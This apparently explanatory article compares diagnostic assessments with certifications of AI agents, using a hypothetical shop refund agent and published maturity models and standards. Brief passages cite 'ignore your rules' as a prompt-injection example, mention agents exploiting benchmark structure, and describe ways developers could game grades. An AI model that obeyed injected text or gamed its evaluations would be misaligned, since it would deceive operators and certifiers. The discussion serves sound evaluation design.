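# Certification and Diagnostic Assessment of AI Systems

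## What is the difference between a diagnostic assessment and a certification?

A diagnostic assessment measures an AI system's behavior and reports its strengths and weaknesses. A certification is an independent body's formal statement that a defined system meets stated requirements. Both can rest on the same tests, but a diagnostic report is mainly for the engineers who will fix the system, while a certificate is for people who will never see the tests, such as customers, regulators or prospective buyers.

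The terms that distinguish a diagnostic assessment from a certification come from conformity assessment, the practice of showing that a product, process, system, person or organisation fulfils stated requirements. Portail Qualité's *Conformity Assessment* (2024), an overview from the Luxembourg government, mentions water, protective clothing, lifts and medical equipment among the things laboratories and inspectors examine. The practice is much older than AI, and AI agents are a recent addition to what it covers. These systems are built around a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text), and they plan, call tools and take actions with limited human direction.

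An online shop might use such an agent to answer its customers. The agent reads a customer's message, looks up the order, consults the shop's refund policy and can issue a refund through the payment system. It may refund up to 200 euros without a person's approval, and larger refunds go to an employee. The shop would like to know whether that limit holds and how often the agent pays the wrong people. A second retailer, which is considering the same agent but cannot test it, would like to know the same things.

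### The vocabulary of conformity assessment

Certifiers in most industries share the definitions in ISO/IEC 17000, *Conformity assessment* (2020). ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations, write the rules for conformity assessment, but ISO itself certifies nothing, according to its introductory page, also titled *Conformity assessment*.

The object of conformity assessment is whatever the requirements apply to. It can be a product, a service, a person, a claim, an organisation or a combination of these, so somebody has to choose what to assess. In the shop's case, the object could be the language model, the whole agent with its tools and permissions, or the way the shop's managers supervise it. A certificate for one of these would establish little about the others. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026)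 argues for attaching verification to a defined AI service or decision process, and for reassessing when the operator deploys an updated model. It points out that the same model may screen job applicants in one place and draft emails in another, and that perhaps only the screening needs an independent check.

A specified requirement is a stated need or expectation. It can be exact or very general. CEN's *European Standards and conformity assessment*, guidance from one of Europe's standards bodies, gives both "2 m ± 5 cm" and "safe" as examples. "The agent handles refunds responsibly" would qualify, but two certifiers could read it differently and reach opposite decisions. "The agent issues no refund above 200 euros without an employee's approval" leaves much less room for interpretation. Writing requirements this precise is a large part of the difficulty of certifying AI. A working group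 of certification and AI specialists warned in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024) that unless governments state what certification is meant to achieve, assessors "won't know what they are looking for" and buyers will be unable to compare certificates. For CDEI's *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), a British government unit interviewed experts from fields such as aerospace, nuclear safety and medical devices, and found that certification was consistently among the last parts of governance to mature.

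ISO/IEC 17000 classifies assessors by their relation to the object being assessed. The first party provides the object or is itself the object. Here, it is the agent's vendor. A second party has a user's interest in the object, as the second retailer or a consumer organisation does. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the object. An outside consultant's work still counts as first-party if the vendor hires the consultant to act on its behalf and under its control.

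Attestation means issuing a statement, based on a decision, that the object has been shown to fulfil the requirements. The standard calls this declaration when the first party issues the statement and certification when a third party does. However, a third party's attestation that a certifier or laboratory is competent, impartial and consistent is called accreditation. Surveillance is the systematic repetition of assessment activities after approval to keep the statement valid. If the object stops meeting the requirements, the issuer can suspend or withdraw the statement.

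### Where a diagnostic assessment stops

Conformity assessment consists of a series of functions, and diagnostic assessments and certifications differ in how far through that series they go.

The first step is selection, in which the assessor chooses which version of the refund agent to assess, lists the requirements and decides which kinds of conversation to try. The next is determination, which means gathering evidence. Simulated customers ask for refunds, an inspector reads the code that enforces the limit, and an auditor goes through the logs. In review, somebody considers whether the selection and the evidence were suitable and sufficient for the question. A reviewer might object that all the simulated customers were polite. Next comes the decision on whether the evidence shows that the agent meets the requirements. If it does, attestation turns the decision into a certificate. Surveillance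 then repeats some of the work at intervals.

A diagnostic assessment can stop after determination. The standard for product certifiers calls selection and determination together "evaluation", according to ERA's *Evaluation*, a glossary entry from the EU's railway agency. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2025), a draft guide to certification schemes, describes testing schemes that end after determination. Reporting the results of such a scheme is not attestation, because nobody has reviewed them and made a decision based on them. Anyone may then use the results for any purpose, including as input to a certifier's decision under a different scheme.

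The draft guide also allows a laboratory to report that the items it tested fulfil a requirement. This report resembles a certificate but covers only those items, whereas an attestation can cover the entire object. Certifying the refund agent means extending a conclusion about a thousand simulated conversations to every conversation the agent will have while the certificate is valid. Somebody has to take responsibility for extending it, which is why the draft guide calls the decision the defining activity of conformity assessment.

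According to the same draft, every type of product certification includes selection, determination, review, decision and attestation, but only some types include surveillance. A certifier who tests and certifies a single batch of a product has nothing to monitor afterwards. The draft links the need for surveillance to objects that can change significantly over time and to services that a provider delivers continuously, and a refund agent is both. Its certifier could instead set an expiry date and then repeat the whole certification, but if the vendor changes the model or the instructions every few weeks, the certificate would have to expire very soon after it was issued.

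### Two documents from one set of tests

Suppose a laboratory tests version 4.2 of the refund agent in a copy of the shop's systems. The two documents below use the same invented results.

> **Diagnostic report on the refund agent, version 4.2.** The agent showed two strengths. In 600 conversations where simulated customers pressed for more than 200 euros, it never paid above the limit without an employee's approval, and the log recorded every refund. It also showed three weaknesses. First, in 1,000 ordinary requests in English and German, it paid 9 customers who had no right to a refund, 7 of whom had missed the return deadline. Second, in the same requests, it refused 31 customers who did have a right to a refund. Third, it gave the wrong return deadline in 11 of 100 Polish conversations. We did not examine how the agent behaves while the fraud-screening service is down, because the shop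 gave us no access to that service. We recommend calculating the deadline in ordinary code instead of leaving it to the model, looking into the 31 refusals, correcting the Polish policy text, and arranging a test with fraud screening switched off.

> Certificate of conformity for the refund agent, version 4.2
>
> Scope: This certificate covers refund requests in English and German through the shop's web chat, with the language model, instructions and tools listed in the annex, and with fraud screening in operation. It covers refunds up to 200 euros.
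>
> Requirements and acceptance criteria:
>
> 1. The agent pays no refund above 200 euros without an employee's approval. Criterion: none in 600 attempts.
> 2. The agent wrongly pays refunds in at most 2 percent of ordinary requests. Criterion: no more than 12 in 1,000.
> 3. The agent logs every refund. Criterion: no missing entries.
>
> Decision: The certification body has reviewed the evidence and concludes that version 4.2 fulfils requirements 1 to 3 within this scope.
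>
> This certificate was issued on 1 December 2026. It expires on 30 November 2027, or on any change to the model, instructions, tools or refund limit. The certification body examines a sample of the logs every three months.

Both documents are accurate. The certificate leaves out the 31 customers who should have been refunded, because no requirement concerns them, and the Polish errors, because its scope excludes Polish. A shopper who took the certificate to mean that the agent treats customers fairly would be wrong, even though the certifier had done nothing improper. The diagnostic report contains far more information, but the second retailer still has to decide whether nine wrong payments in a thousand is good enough.

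The table sets the two instruments side by side.

| | Diagnostic assessment | Certification |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To find strengths and weaknesses, usually in order to improve the system | To let others rely on a claim without examining the evidence |
| Output | A profile, a score or recommendations | A decision and, if it is favourable, a certificate |
| Audience | Developers, operators, expert buyers | Customers, regulators, buyers without the means to test |
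| Missing evidence | The report records a gap | The requirement stays undemonstrated, so the certifier refuses or narrows the scope |
| Cost of an error | A missed fault or a needless repair, mostly for whoever ordered the work | Outsiders rely on a false statement, or a sound system fails to get approval |
| Duration | A finding about one version at one time, with no formal end | Valid until expiry, suspension or withdrawal |
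| Responsibility | The assessor answers for the measurements, the reader for what follows from them | The certifier answers for the decision, the provider for keeping the system as certified |

The economic case for certification rests mainly on its having a different audience from a diagnostic assessment. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) compares AI to a used-car market in which buyers cannot tell good from bad and so discount every seller's claims. It cites a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners in which 73 percent agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices are likely to do better financially, but only 14 percent rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. A forty-page diagnostic report would not help most of these people. The paper argues for certification and the survey is small, but the results suggest that even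 professional investors lack the skill to read the evidence directly.

Diagnostic assessments and certifications differ sharply in how they treat missing evidence. Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026) grade released agents with a maturity model, *AgentStripes*, and report a range of possible levels when they could not check a requirement. This is honest and useful in a diagnosis. A certifier cannot give a range because it must decide whether fulfilment has been demonstrated, so an agent that nobody could examine properly gets the same answer as one that failed.

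By issuing a certificate, a certifier vouches that there has been a suitable and adequate demonstration that the system meets the requirements. ISO/IEC notes in its definition of attestation that this is not in itself a contractual or legal guarantee. If the certified agent overpays, the shop cannot assume that the certifier owes it the money.

### Audits, benchmarks, licences and declarations

In an audit, an auditor gathers information about an object and judges objectively how far it fulfils requirements set beforehand. Auditing is part of determination, so it can end once the auditor has recorded, for example, that the shop meets six of eight requirements. An audit leads to a certificate only when a third party then reviews the findings and decides on them.

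A benchmark is narrower still, consisting of a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule. A high score on a customer-service benchmark shows how one configuration of the agent did on those tasks. Naik and colleagues point out that it does not show whether the agent waits for approval before taking consequential actions. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) similarly distinguishes tests, which produce evidence about what a model does, from audit, certification and accreditation, which check a claim, the party making it, or the assessor.

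A licence is an authority's permission to do something that would be unlawful without it. A licence can depend on a certificate, and *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, treats licensing as certification made mandatory before release. Several commenters wanted licences for high-risk foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build. Others objected that this would protect established companies from new competitors, and NTIA thought that requiring certification for every AI system would be impractical. The refund agent's certificate is voluntary, so the shop could run the agent without it unless a law or contract required one.

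A supplier's declaration is the closest alternative to certification because it includes a decision that the object meets requirements, but that decision is not independent. Portail Qualité considers this acceptable for simple, low-risk products, and also for new and complex ones whose manufacturer understands them better than any outside body, provided that the manufacturer has an accredited department separate from design and sales. Most AI rules also ask for self-assessment. In the twenty-jurisdiction survey, 90 of 136 provisions record self-assessment and 30 allow an independent third party, with some overlap where an instrument offers a choice.

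These terms are often used loosely. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) describes a structured self-assessment of a system that reads emotions from faces, using a catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. "Self-certification" is a contradiction in ISO/IEC terms, and the paper acknowledges that the exercise is not the conformity assessment that the EU's AI Act requires. An assessment can also be independent without leading to a certification decision. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, 2026) presents a process in which outsiders interview people involved with an AI system, place its practices on a maturity matrix and write a report. Early trials suggested that the process is good at finding problems specific to each system, which is a diagnostic strength.

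### The two wrong decisions

A yes-or-no decision based on uncertain evidence can approve a system that does not meet the requirement (false acceptance) or refuse one that does (false rejection). Measurement specialists call the probabilities of these errors consumer's risk and producer's risk, respectively, after the party each error usually harms. Both terms appear in OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a legal metrology guide.

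If the certifier wrongly accepts the refund agent, the shop and the second retailer that bought the agent because of its certificate both pay refunds to people who aren't entitled to them. The certifier's reputation also suffers if anyone finds out. If the certifier wrongly rejects the agent, the vendor loses sales and pays for another round of tests, and the shop's employees keep handling refunds that a sound agent could have handled.

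With a fixed amount of testing, a certifier can reduce one risk only by increasing the other. The metrology guide distinguishes the tolerance limit, which bounds the true value, from the acceptance limit, which bounds the measured one. In the certificate above, the tolerance limit is 2 percent wrongly paid refunds and the acceptance limit is 12 in 1,000, or 1.2 percent. The gap between them is a guard band, a margin for sampling error. Without it, the certifier would accept up to 20 wrong payments in 1,000, and an agent with a true error rate of 2.5 percent would pass about 18 percent of the time. With the limit at 12, it passes about 0.3 percent of the time. But the guard band also makes good agents more likely to fail. An agent with a true error rate of 1 percent, well inside the requirement, fails about 21 percent of the time with the limit at 12, compared with fewer than one test in 500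 with the limit at 20. These figures assume that the test requests are a random sample of what real customers will ask, which is an optimistic assumption for an agent.

The guide calls choosing the limits a matter of "business or policy decisions", and the people most exposed to false acceptance often have no part in it. A diagnostic report sets no acceptance limit, so neither error can occur in this form, though the measurements can still be poor. A retailer that reads that an agent makes nine wrong payments in a thousand and then buys it has made its own acceptance decision, even if it never considered where the limit should be.

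## Can a diagnostic grade serve as a certificate?

Some diagnostic assessments end in a single grade. A grade is easier to use than a list of strengths and weaknesses, so a buyer like the second retailer may treat a good one as approval. AgentStripes, the maturity model that Naik and colleagues published in October 2026, is a useful case for judging whether that is safe. Its designers advise against using its grades as certificates, even though the grades look a lot like them.

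### How AgentStripes arrives at a grade

AgentStripes gives one released version of an agent between 0 and 7 stripes. The grade is based only on evidence of how well the developers built that version to be reliable, safe and observable, not on how well the agent does its job. A refund agent could earn many stripes and still misread the shop's return policy.

Assessors rate 40 capabilities in 12 areas, such as tool design, security and human oversight. One capability is preventing a run from continuing without limit. Another is making actions with real-world effects wait for a person's approval, or constraining them in some other way. Each capability gets a rating of 0 (absent), 1 (basic), 2 (adequate) or 3 (strong). A safeguard that exists only in the instructions to the language model gets at most 1.

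Each rating also carries an evidence grade. The table shows what the grades would mean for the refund agent's 200-euro limit.

| Evidence grade | Source | Credit | Example for the refund limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | Documentation | 0.50 | The manual describes the limit |
| E2 | Code or configuration | 0.70 | An assessor finds the check in the payment code |
| E3 | The developer's own runs | 0.85 | The vendor supplies records of blocked refunds |
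| E4 | A published test suite | 0.95 | Anyone can rerun the vendor's tests |
| E5a | The assessor's sandbox | 1.00 | The assessor tries to get past the limit |
| E5b | Independent testing | 1.00 | A party independent of vendor and assessor tries |

A capability's credit is its rating divided by 3, multiplied by the credit for the evidence. A strong refund limit that the assessor has found in the code earns 3/3 × 0.70 = 0.70. Good evidence can partly make up for weaker engineering, and good engineering can partly make up for weaker evidence. A strong limit that the vendor has only described earns 3/3 × 0.50 = 0.50, slightly more than an adequate one in the code, which earns 2/3 × 0.70 = 0.47. The score is a weighted average of the credits on a scale of 0 to 100, with weights of 3, 2 or 1 depending on how much harm a weakness could do. Every 12.5 points earn one stripe.

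Three gates can then cap the grade. Under the basics gate, an agent gets no stripes if nobody can tell what it is for, how to run it or what its tools do, or if its published files contain working passwords or keys. The safety gate allows at most one stripe if any of up to six safety capabilities is less than adequate. The demonstration gate allows at most two stripes until somebody has shown the safety behaviors in actual runs. The developer's own runs raise that cap to four stripes, a rerunnable suite or the assessor's sandbox raises it to six, and only independent testing allows seven. For example, an agent whose score of 80 would otherwise earn six stripes is limited to one if it hides its own errors.

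### A trial on 30 repositories

Naik and colleagues tried the method on 30 public Python repositories. For each one, three language-model judges read up to 90,000 characters of selected code and documentation. Nobody ran the agents, so no grade could exceed two stripes. Eighteen repositories received a level: 17 got one stripe and one got two. The method could not decide the other 12 because the selections left out files that the judges needed. In one case, the documentation described a sandbox for running code, but the selection did not include the code that was supposed to implement it.

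The levels were repeatable only when the evidence stayed the same. A second panel that read the same selections gave 27 of the 30 repositories the same level as the first panel. In a separate comparison of 22 repositories, both the panel and most of the selections changed, and only 11 levels matched, no better than chance.

The panels agreed much more often on individual ratings than on levels. Even in the second comparison, they gave the same rating to 84 percent of the capabilities they both rated. But if one panel left a gate capability unrated, the whole level could change. An engineer looking for things to fix could probably use ratings this consistent, but a certifier could not rely on the levels, because two honest assessments of the same release would too often lead to opposite decisions.

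### A ladder for purchasing decisions

The industry consortium MLCommons (2025) asked its community which evaluations they would need if they were buyers deciding whether to launch an agent that can place orders or issue refunds. Later that year, McGregor, Nathani and colleagues (2025) proposed a prototype ladder for the consortium in *Agentic Product Maturity Ladder V0.1*. A product receives a separate grade for each task. At R0, research results suggest that the agent may be able to do the task. At R1, it can do the task in ordinary circumstances, and at R2, it stays within its supported tasks. R3 covers confidentiality, user control and unusual situations, R4 covers attacks, and R5 covers remaining qualities such as predictability.

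The ladder relies on benchmark results and AgentStripes mainly on safeguards, so the shop could not use one in place of the other.

McGregor and colleagues also expect compliance teams to use the ladder for continuing conformity assessment and standards organisations to use it for shared product thresholds. As of December 2025, however, they had not built a product benchmark for any task. For retail order management, which includes returns and exchanges, they looked at how often agents completed tasks four times in a row and judged the results too weak to justify the R1 benchmark. They expected this to change soon, and agents have improved a great deal since.

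Better scores on the existing benchmarks would not be enough for R1. McGregor and colleagues argue that a research benchmark can show that agents cannot do a task but is only weak evidence that they can, because an agent may exploit the benchmark's structure. The MLCommons page about the ladder gives a hypothetical example of an agent that scores 95 percent at the research level and 54 percent at the next.

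### Evidence for one use does not carry over to another

Educational measurement, the study of exams and other tests of people, has dealt with this problem for decades. In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, Kane (2013) argues that validation applies to a particular interpretation or use of a test's scores, not to the test itself. Whoever proposes a use should spell out each step from the test performance to the decision and support it with evidence, with more support for more ambitious claims. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, separates interpretation from use more sharply and argues that they need different methods. In *Understanding validity and fairness issues in high stakes*, Chatterji applies Kane's approach to decisions such as certifying teachers.

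Different uses also need different kinds of precision. A teacher who uses a maths test to plan lessons needs reliable sub-scores for fractions and geometry. A body that licenses pilots needs precision near the pass mark, but has little need to distinguish very good pilots from excellent ones. The American Educational Research Association and two other professional bodies publish the main US guidance on such questions, the *Standards for Educational & Psychological Testing* (2014). The *Standards* have separate chapters on measurement error, pass marks and credentialing.

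Naik and colleagues apply Kane's approach to their own model and divide the argument into four steps. First, the ratings must reflect what the files show. Second, other judges using a different selection of files must reach the same level. Third, a low level must mean weak safeguards, not missing evidence. Fourth, the level must support the decision someone wants to base on it. The trial provides some evidence for the first two steps. The paper lists no evidence for the fourth, and the user study that could supply some is "not planned".

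This is why they rule out using a level to accept an agent for deployment, show conformity or certify it. They also rule out public rankings and predictions of incidents. They intend levels to be used for planning improvements, helping reviewers sort through agents, and research. A wrong level can do harm there too, but someone will normally look at the underlying ratings before acting.

Swapping one safety score for another can mislead a buyer. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han et al., 2026) compared three agent-safety benchmarks on the same 18 models and found that they ranked the models differently. One small model, Llama-3.1-8B, came first on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, and last at recognising harmless records of agent activity as harmless. A model can do well on AgentHarm without refusing anything, because a model that attempts a harmful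 task and fails also gets a good safety score. The models date from 2024 and 2025, but testing newer ones would not remove this ambiguity.

### Errors near the pass mark

Suppose a certifier scores AI systems from 0 to 100 and certifies those that score at least 60. The refund agent's true score, meaning its average over many repetitions of the assessment, is 62. If the measurement error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points, the agent fails whenever the error lowers its score by more than 2 points, or 0.4 standard deviations, which happens in about 34 percent of assessments. An agent with a true score of 58 passes about 34 percent of the time, and one with a true score of 70 fails only about 2 percent of the time.

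An error of 5 points is not unusually large. In the AgentStripes trial, the headline scores of the two assessments differed by 5.0 points on average when the selections of files changed.

Classification consistency is the chance that two assessments of the same agent lead to the same decision. For the agent at 62, it is 55 percent, barely better than chance. A scheme with this problem could still report excellent overall agreement if most of the agents in its trial were far from the pass mark.

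Retakes make false acceptance more likely. If the vendor of an agent with a true score of 58 may try three times and keep the best result, it gets a certificate about 72 percent of the time without improving the agent.

The same score could also be a poor diagnosis. For an agent at this level, a test of 100 independent pass-or-fail tasks would give an error of roughly 5 points. If 10 of those tasks concern return deadlines, the error on the deadline sub-score is about 15 points, too large for the vendor to tell whether deadlines are a weakness. Adding tasks about deadlines would help the vendor, but the certifier would gain more from tasks that separate barely acceptable agents from barely unacceptable ones.

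### What a certifier would need besides the grade

Five things would have to be in place before a certifier could rely on a grade.

The first is a justified pass mark. Exam boards often ask experts to estimate the chance that a candidate who is just good enough to pass would answer each question correctly, then add up the estimates to get the pass mark. Retailers and consumer advocates could do this for a set of refund conversations. Alternatively, a certifier could gather agents that experts have independently judged acceptable or unacceptable and find the score that best separates the two groups. Either way, the certifier would have to weigh false acceptances against false rejections.

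Naik and colleagues set their thresholds by their own judgement, without outside experts, and the thresholds affected the grades more than any other part of the scoring. Lowering the safety gate's requirement from adequate to basic would change 13 of the 30 grades, while large random changes to the weights and evidence credits, with the gates left alone, changed at most one. Naik and colleagues also changed the rule for missing evidence after seeing the first results. Under the old rules, no repository was at zero stripes, 26 were at one and 4 were at two. Under the new rules, the same ratings put 9 at zero, 20 at one and 1 at two, counting undecided cases at the lower end of their range.

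Assessors must also agree on the decision, not just on most of the ratings behind it. In the trial, the judges often disagreed about which releases fell short on two safety capabilities: reporting failures and keeping outside content separate from instructions. A refund agent needs both, since any customer can write "ignore your rules" in a message. All the judges were language models from one family, so they may have made the same mistakes, and no human rated the releases for comparison.

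The grade also needs to be linked to outcomes. The trial provides no evidence connecting stripes to failures in use, and Naik and colleagues write that any claim that more stripes mean fewer failures "would be unsupported" for now. Even evidence that higher grades predict general reliability may not be enough for a refund agent. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, incorrect charges and refunds are the most common violations it has recorded, and an agent's reliability depends heavily on the type of task. The certifier should want to know specifically whether agents with high grades make fewer wrong refunds.

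To know its false-acceptance rate, a certifier needs an independent way to find out which agents were truly unacceptable. The rate also depends on who applies. If half the applicants in the example above have a true score of 58 and half have 62, about a third of the certificates go to agents below the pass mark. If half are at 50 and half at 70, only about 2 percent do. A certifier that attracts borderline vendors could therefore have a much higher false-acceptance rate than competitors that use the same test.

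Finally, the grade must resist gaming. A developer could set a limit of a million steps on each run, add an approval function that approves everything, or document safeguards that do not exist. Naik and colleagues plan tests with planted examples of such tricks but have not yet run them. They estimate that fabricated records of test runs could earn an agent up to four stripes. Wang and colleagues found a weakness in one safety benchmark, where a program that answered "unsafe" to every question would beat five of 21 real models on the main score. McGregor and colleagues plan to keep test cases secret and replace them regularly, which should make the ladder harder to game than a public checklist.

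Naik and colleagues propose a validation study that addresses most of this list. At least two human experts would rate each agent, alongside language-model judges from two or more providers, and none of the assessors would have helped develop the method. Other teams, who do not see the grades, would inject faults into the agents' tools and networks and attack the agents. The researchers would check whether agents with higher scores recover more often, and whether agents that fail the safety gate commit more violations than agents with similar scores that pass it. They would also estimate each gate's false-positive and false-negative rates against independent judgements of harm.

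The study would be much larger than the trial. By their estimates, it would take about 170 agents to measure agreement on the levels with reasonable precision, and about 160 on each side of the safety gate to measure a difference of 10 percentage points in violations. Even then, a good result would support using the levels only for the kinds of agents in the sample. A certifier of refund agents would have to show that its applicants are similar to those agents.

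### Do hard gates already make a grade a certificate?

A defender of grades could reply that AgentStripes already has most of what makes a certificate useful. Its safety gate prevents good documentation from compensating for a missing approval step, and its top level requires independent testing. A result applies to one version and lapses with a new release, and after twelve months an assessor must repeat the assessment before anyone reuses the result. Similarly, an agent that does poorly at one level of the MLCommons ladder is "not eligible" for the next. If a buyer insists on five stripes, the practical effect is much the same as insisting on a certificate.

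This reply has considerable merit. An agent gets credit for demonstrated control of its actions only if testers reach every consequential tool in at least one scenario, include attacks, repeat each scenario at least five times and see no unauthorised action. For the refund agent, meeting this standard is close to meeting the certificate's requirement that it pay nothing above 200 euros without approval. A grade based on these tests is certainly more informative than a certificate based on documents alone.

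However, hard gates increase the need for reliable decisions. The refund agent does not run code, so it is assessed on five safety capabilities instead of six. Suppose an assessor gets each of the five decisions right 95 percent of the time, and the errors are independent. A sound agent would then pass all five only 77 percent of the time, while an agent with one serious fault would pass about 4 percent of the time. Many certifiers would accept those error rates, but nobody has established the 95 percent figure, and in the trial, 9 of the one-stripe grades depended on a single rating.

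Converting evidence into pass or fail is easier than choosing the threshold. In *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026) propose software that turns evidence from many tools into success or failure and keeps an overall status up to date. They prefer this to a static certificate. Such software can apply a threshold very consistently, but somebody still has to choose it, and the second retailer has no better basis for insisting on five stripes than on three.

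The gates also test something slightly different from what the shop needs. AgentStripes checks that no action happens without the approval or constraint that the vendor claims for the release. If the vendor claims a limit of 500 euros and the agent respects it, the agent passes, although the shop wanted 200. The ladder's "controlled" level is about whether the agent acts at the direction of its user, but the user here is the customer, who will consent to a refund of 500 euros. A grade could stand in for the shop's certificate only if someone first wrote the 200-euro limit and the employee's approval into the requirements.

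## What would a certificate for an AI agent have to cover?

The certifier first has to choose what to certify: the vendor's way of managing AI, the language model, the agent built around that model, or the agent as a particular shop runs it. The second retailer mainly wants to know whether the agent will pay the right people, so the certifier has to choose something whose assessment can show that.

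### What a certificate for AI management shows

Companies can already get a certificate for how they manage AI. ISO/IEC 42001, published on 18 December 2023, sets the requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, objectives and processes an organisation uses to govern its AI work (ISO and IEC, 2023).

The standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), leaves many important choices to the organisation. The organisation decides which of its activities the system covers and which risks are acceptable. It assesses the possible consequences for itself, individuals and society, then chooses controls, which are measures that change a risk. It must compare its controls with a reference list and explain in a "statement of applicability" why it included or left out each one. Designated managers approve the plan and accept the remaining risk. Other clauses require competent staff,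 monitoring, internal audits and correction of faults.

If the refund agent's vendor applied for this certificate, the auditor could check that the vendor had recognised overpayment as a risk, chosen the 200-euro limit as a control and made somebody responsible for it. These checks are useful because a vendor that tracks its changes and investigates its failures is more likely to keep the agent in good order. But the vendor could decide that wrongly paying 5 percent of customers is acceptable, document that decision properly and probably still conform to the standard. A note in the standard warns that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect". *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Information Technology Artificial Intelligence Management Systems*, a page by the certifier SAI Assurance, describes the standard as a way to manage AI risks across an organisation rather than examine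 specific applications in detail.

In *CEDAR-42001*, Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2026) give some idea of how far conformity and assurance can diverge. They split the standard into 159 audit questions and answered them for Meridian Robotics, a fictional operator of a fleet of autonomous mobile robots. They wrote Meridian's policies, risk records and internal messages, and made some of them contradict each other. Of the 159 answers, 143 (89.9 percent) conformed.

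The researchers then scored the practice behind each answer from 0 to 4 on five dimensions. They called assurance high if the average score for monitoring, improvement and coordination across the system was at least 2.5. Only 49 of the 143 conforming answers (34.3 percent) met this definition. Under four other definitions, the share ranged from 22.4 to 46.2 percent.

Meridian was much better at documenting its practices than at checking whether they worked, averaging 2.78 for traceability but only 1.86 for monitoring. It had tested its emergency stops well, but nobody monitored how its AI models performed in service, and the management system's scope left out the network that carries stop commands to the robots.

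We can infer little about real companies from the percentages, since the researchers invented the evidence and chose the thresholds. A low score also meant weak evidence rather than a failed control. Meridian had seven major nonconformities, so a real auditor would presumably have withheld the certificate until it fixed them. The balance of the questions is more informative for a certifier, because 127 of the 159 concerned the organisation's governance and only 32 concerned a particular part of the robots, such as sensing or control.

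Surve and colleagues also applied their questions to an October 2023 accident involving a robotaxi operated by Cruise. Another vehicle had knocked a pedestrian into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi stopped, but then pulled over with the pedestrian still underneath. Public records were enough to answer 51 of the 159 questions, and 50 of those answers were nonconformities. This does not show that an audit would have found the problems beforehand, because incident reports concentrate on failures and the researchers already knew what had gone wrong.

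The exercise is more useful for locating the causes. The vehicle lost track of where the pedestrian was, its control software made it pull over, remote staff could not intervene in time, and the company communicated poorly about the accident. A brake test would probably have found nothing wrong. Similarly, the payment system may issue a wrong refund, but the cause may be a return date that the language model misread an hour earlier.

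The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Global group of experts advises on concrete steps* (2024) calls for joint certificates that combine elements of management-system and product certification. For the refund agent, the management part would cover how the vendor handles changes and incidents, and the product part would cover what the agent does. Some voluntary schemes, such as AIUC-1, already address agents more directly than ISO/IEC 42001 does.

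### Abstraction errors

A correct finding about one part of a system can lead to a wrong conclusion about the whole. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call this an abstraction error. They write about audits of leading AI developers, but the four ways they expect such errors to arise also apply to a refund agent.

An auditor may look at the most visible system and miss a riskier one. For example, the vendor might have a carefully limited agent for customers and a second one for shop employees that can refund any amount. The tested configuration may also differ from the one in use, and the same model can behave quite differently with other instructions, filters or tools. Components that are safe on their own may be unsafe in combination, as when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat causes harm once it can chain several tools. A company may also protect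 its public interface well but its internal systems badly, which could let someone bypass the agent by stealing the shop's payment key.

Because of these errors, the certificate can't focus mainly on the language model. A well-behaved model is not enough, and Brundage and colleagues point out that strong controls can keep a model with worrying tendencies low-risk. Faults also occur outside the model. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) describes an agent that screened new customers for a Vietnamese bank in a trial run. The agent missed two matches with a UN sanctions list because a misconfigured rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names, a fault that testing the model alone would not have revealed.

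Brundage and colleagues conclude that the company as a whole is the most important unit to audit. A company-level audit makes sense for a developer whose risks include theft of its models and unannounced internal systems. It suits the second retailer less well, because it would be another abstraction error to conclude that this agent respects its refund limit from the fact that its vendor is generally careful. Their advice on reporting applies more easily to the retailer. An auditor should state the assumptions behind a finding, and the finding should lapse when one of them stops being true.

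The remaining options are to certify the agent or each individual deployment. The vendor would prefer to certify the agent once and sell it to many shops. However, each shop has its own payment system, fraud screening and employees, and the agent's safety depends on all of them. A workable compromise is to certify one version of the agent with a listed configuration, and to specify everything the shop must supply as conditions of use. The second retailer could then rely on the certificate only after showing that it meets those conditions.

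Somebody also has to check that the certified agent is the one answering customers. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei et al., 2025) treats this as an open problem, because two instances of the same agent can have different tools, memories and users. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) suggests comparing the identifiers of the model, tool descriptions and controls in run records with those in the documentation. A product name on a certificate is too vague for this, so the annex would need exact version numbers.

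### Certificates for autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes certifying how much an agent may do on its own. It defines five levels by the user's role. At level 1 the user is an operator who directs the work, and at level 2 a collaborator who shares it. At level 3 the user is a consultant whose advice the agent seeks, and at level 4 an approver who deals only with obstacles and consequential actions. At level 5 the user is an observer who can watch the agent and switch it off but cannot otherwise intervene.

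An autonomy certificate would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, instructions, tools and environment. To get one, the developer would give an independent body a working copy of the agent and an autonomy case, a structured argument with evidence that the agent behaves at the claimed level and no higher. The body would run its own private tests before deciding. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would then have to renew it.

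Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice separate from ability. Even a very capable model may have to ask an employee before it pays 300 euros. If the employee counts as the user, the refund agent operates at level 4.

But the level leaves out most of what the second retailer needs to know. An agent that may refund 200 euros without approval and one that may refund 20,000 could both be at level 4. The retailer also needs to know the limit, who approves larger refunds and what the approver sees. Feng and colleagues warn that approvers may stop paying attention and approve everything. They also note that if an agent needs only a simple approval to do something risky, it may be about as dangerous as one that needs none.

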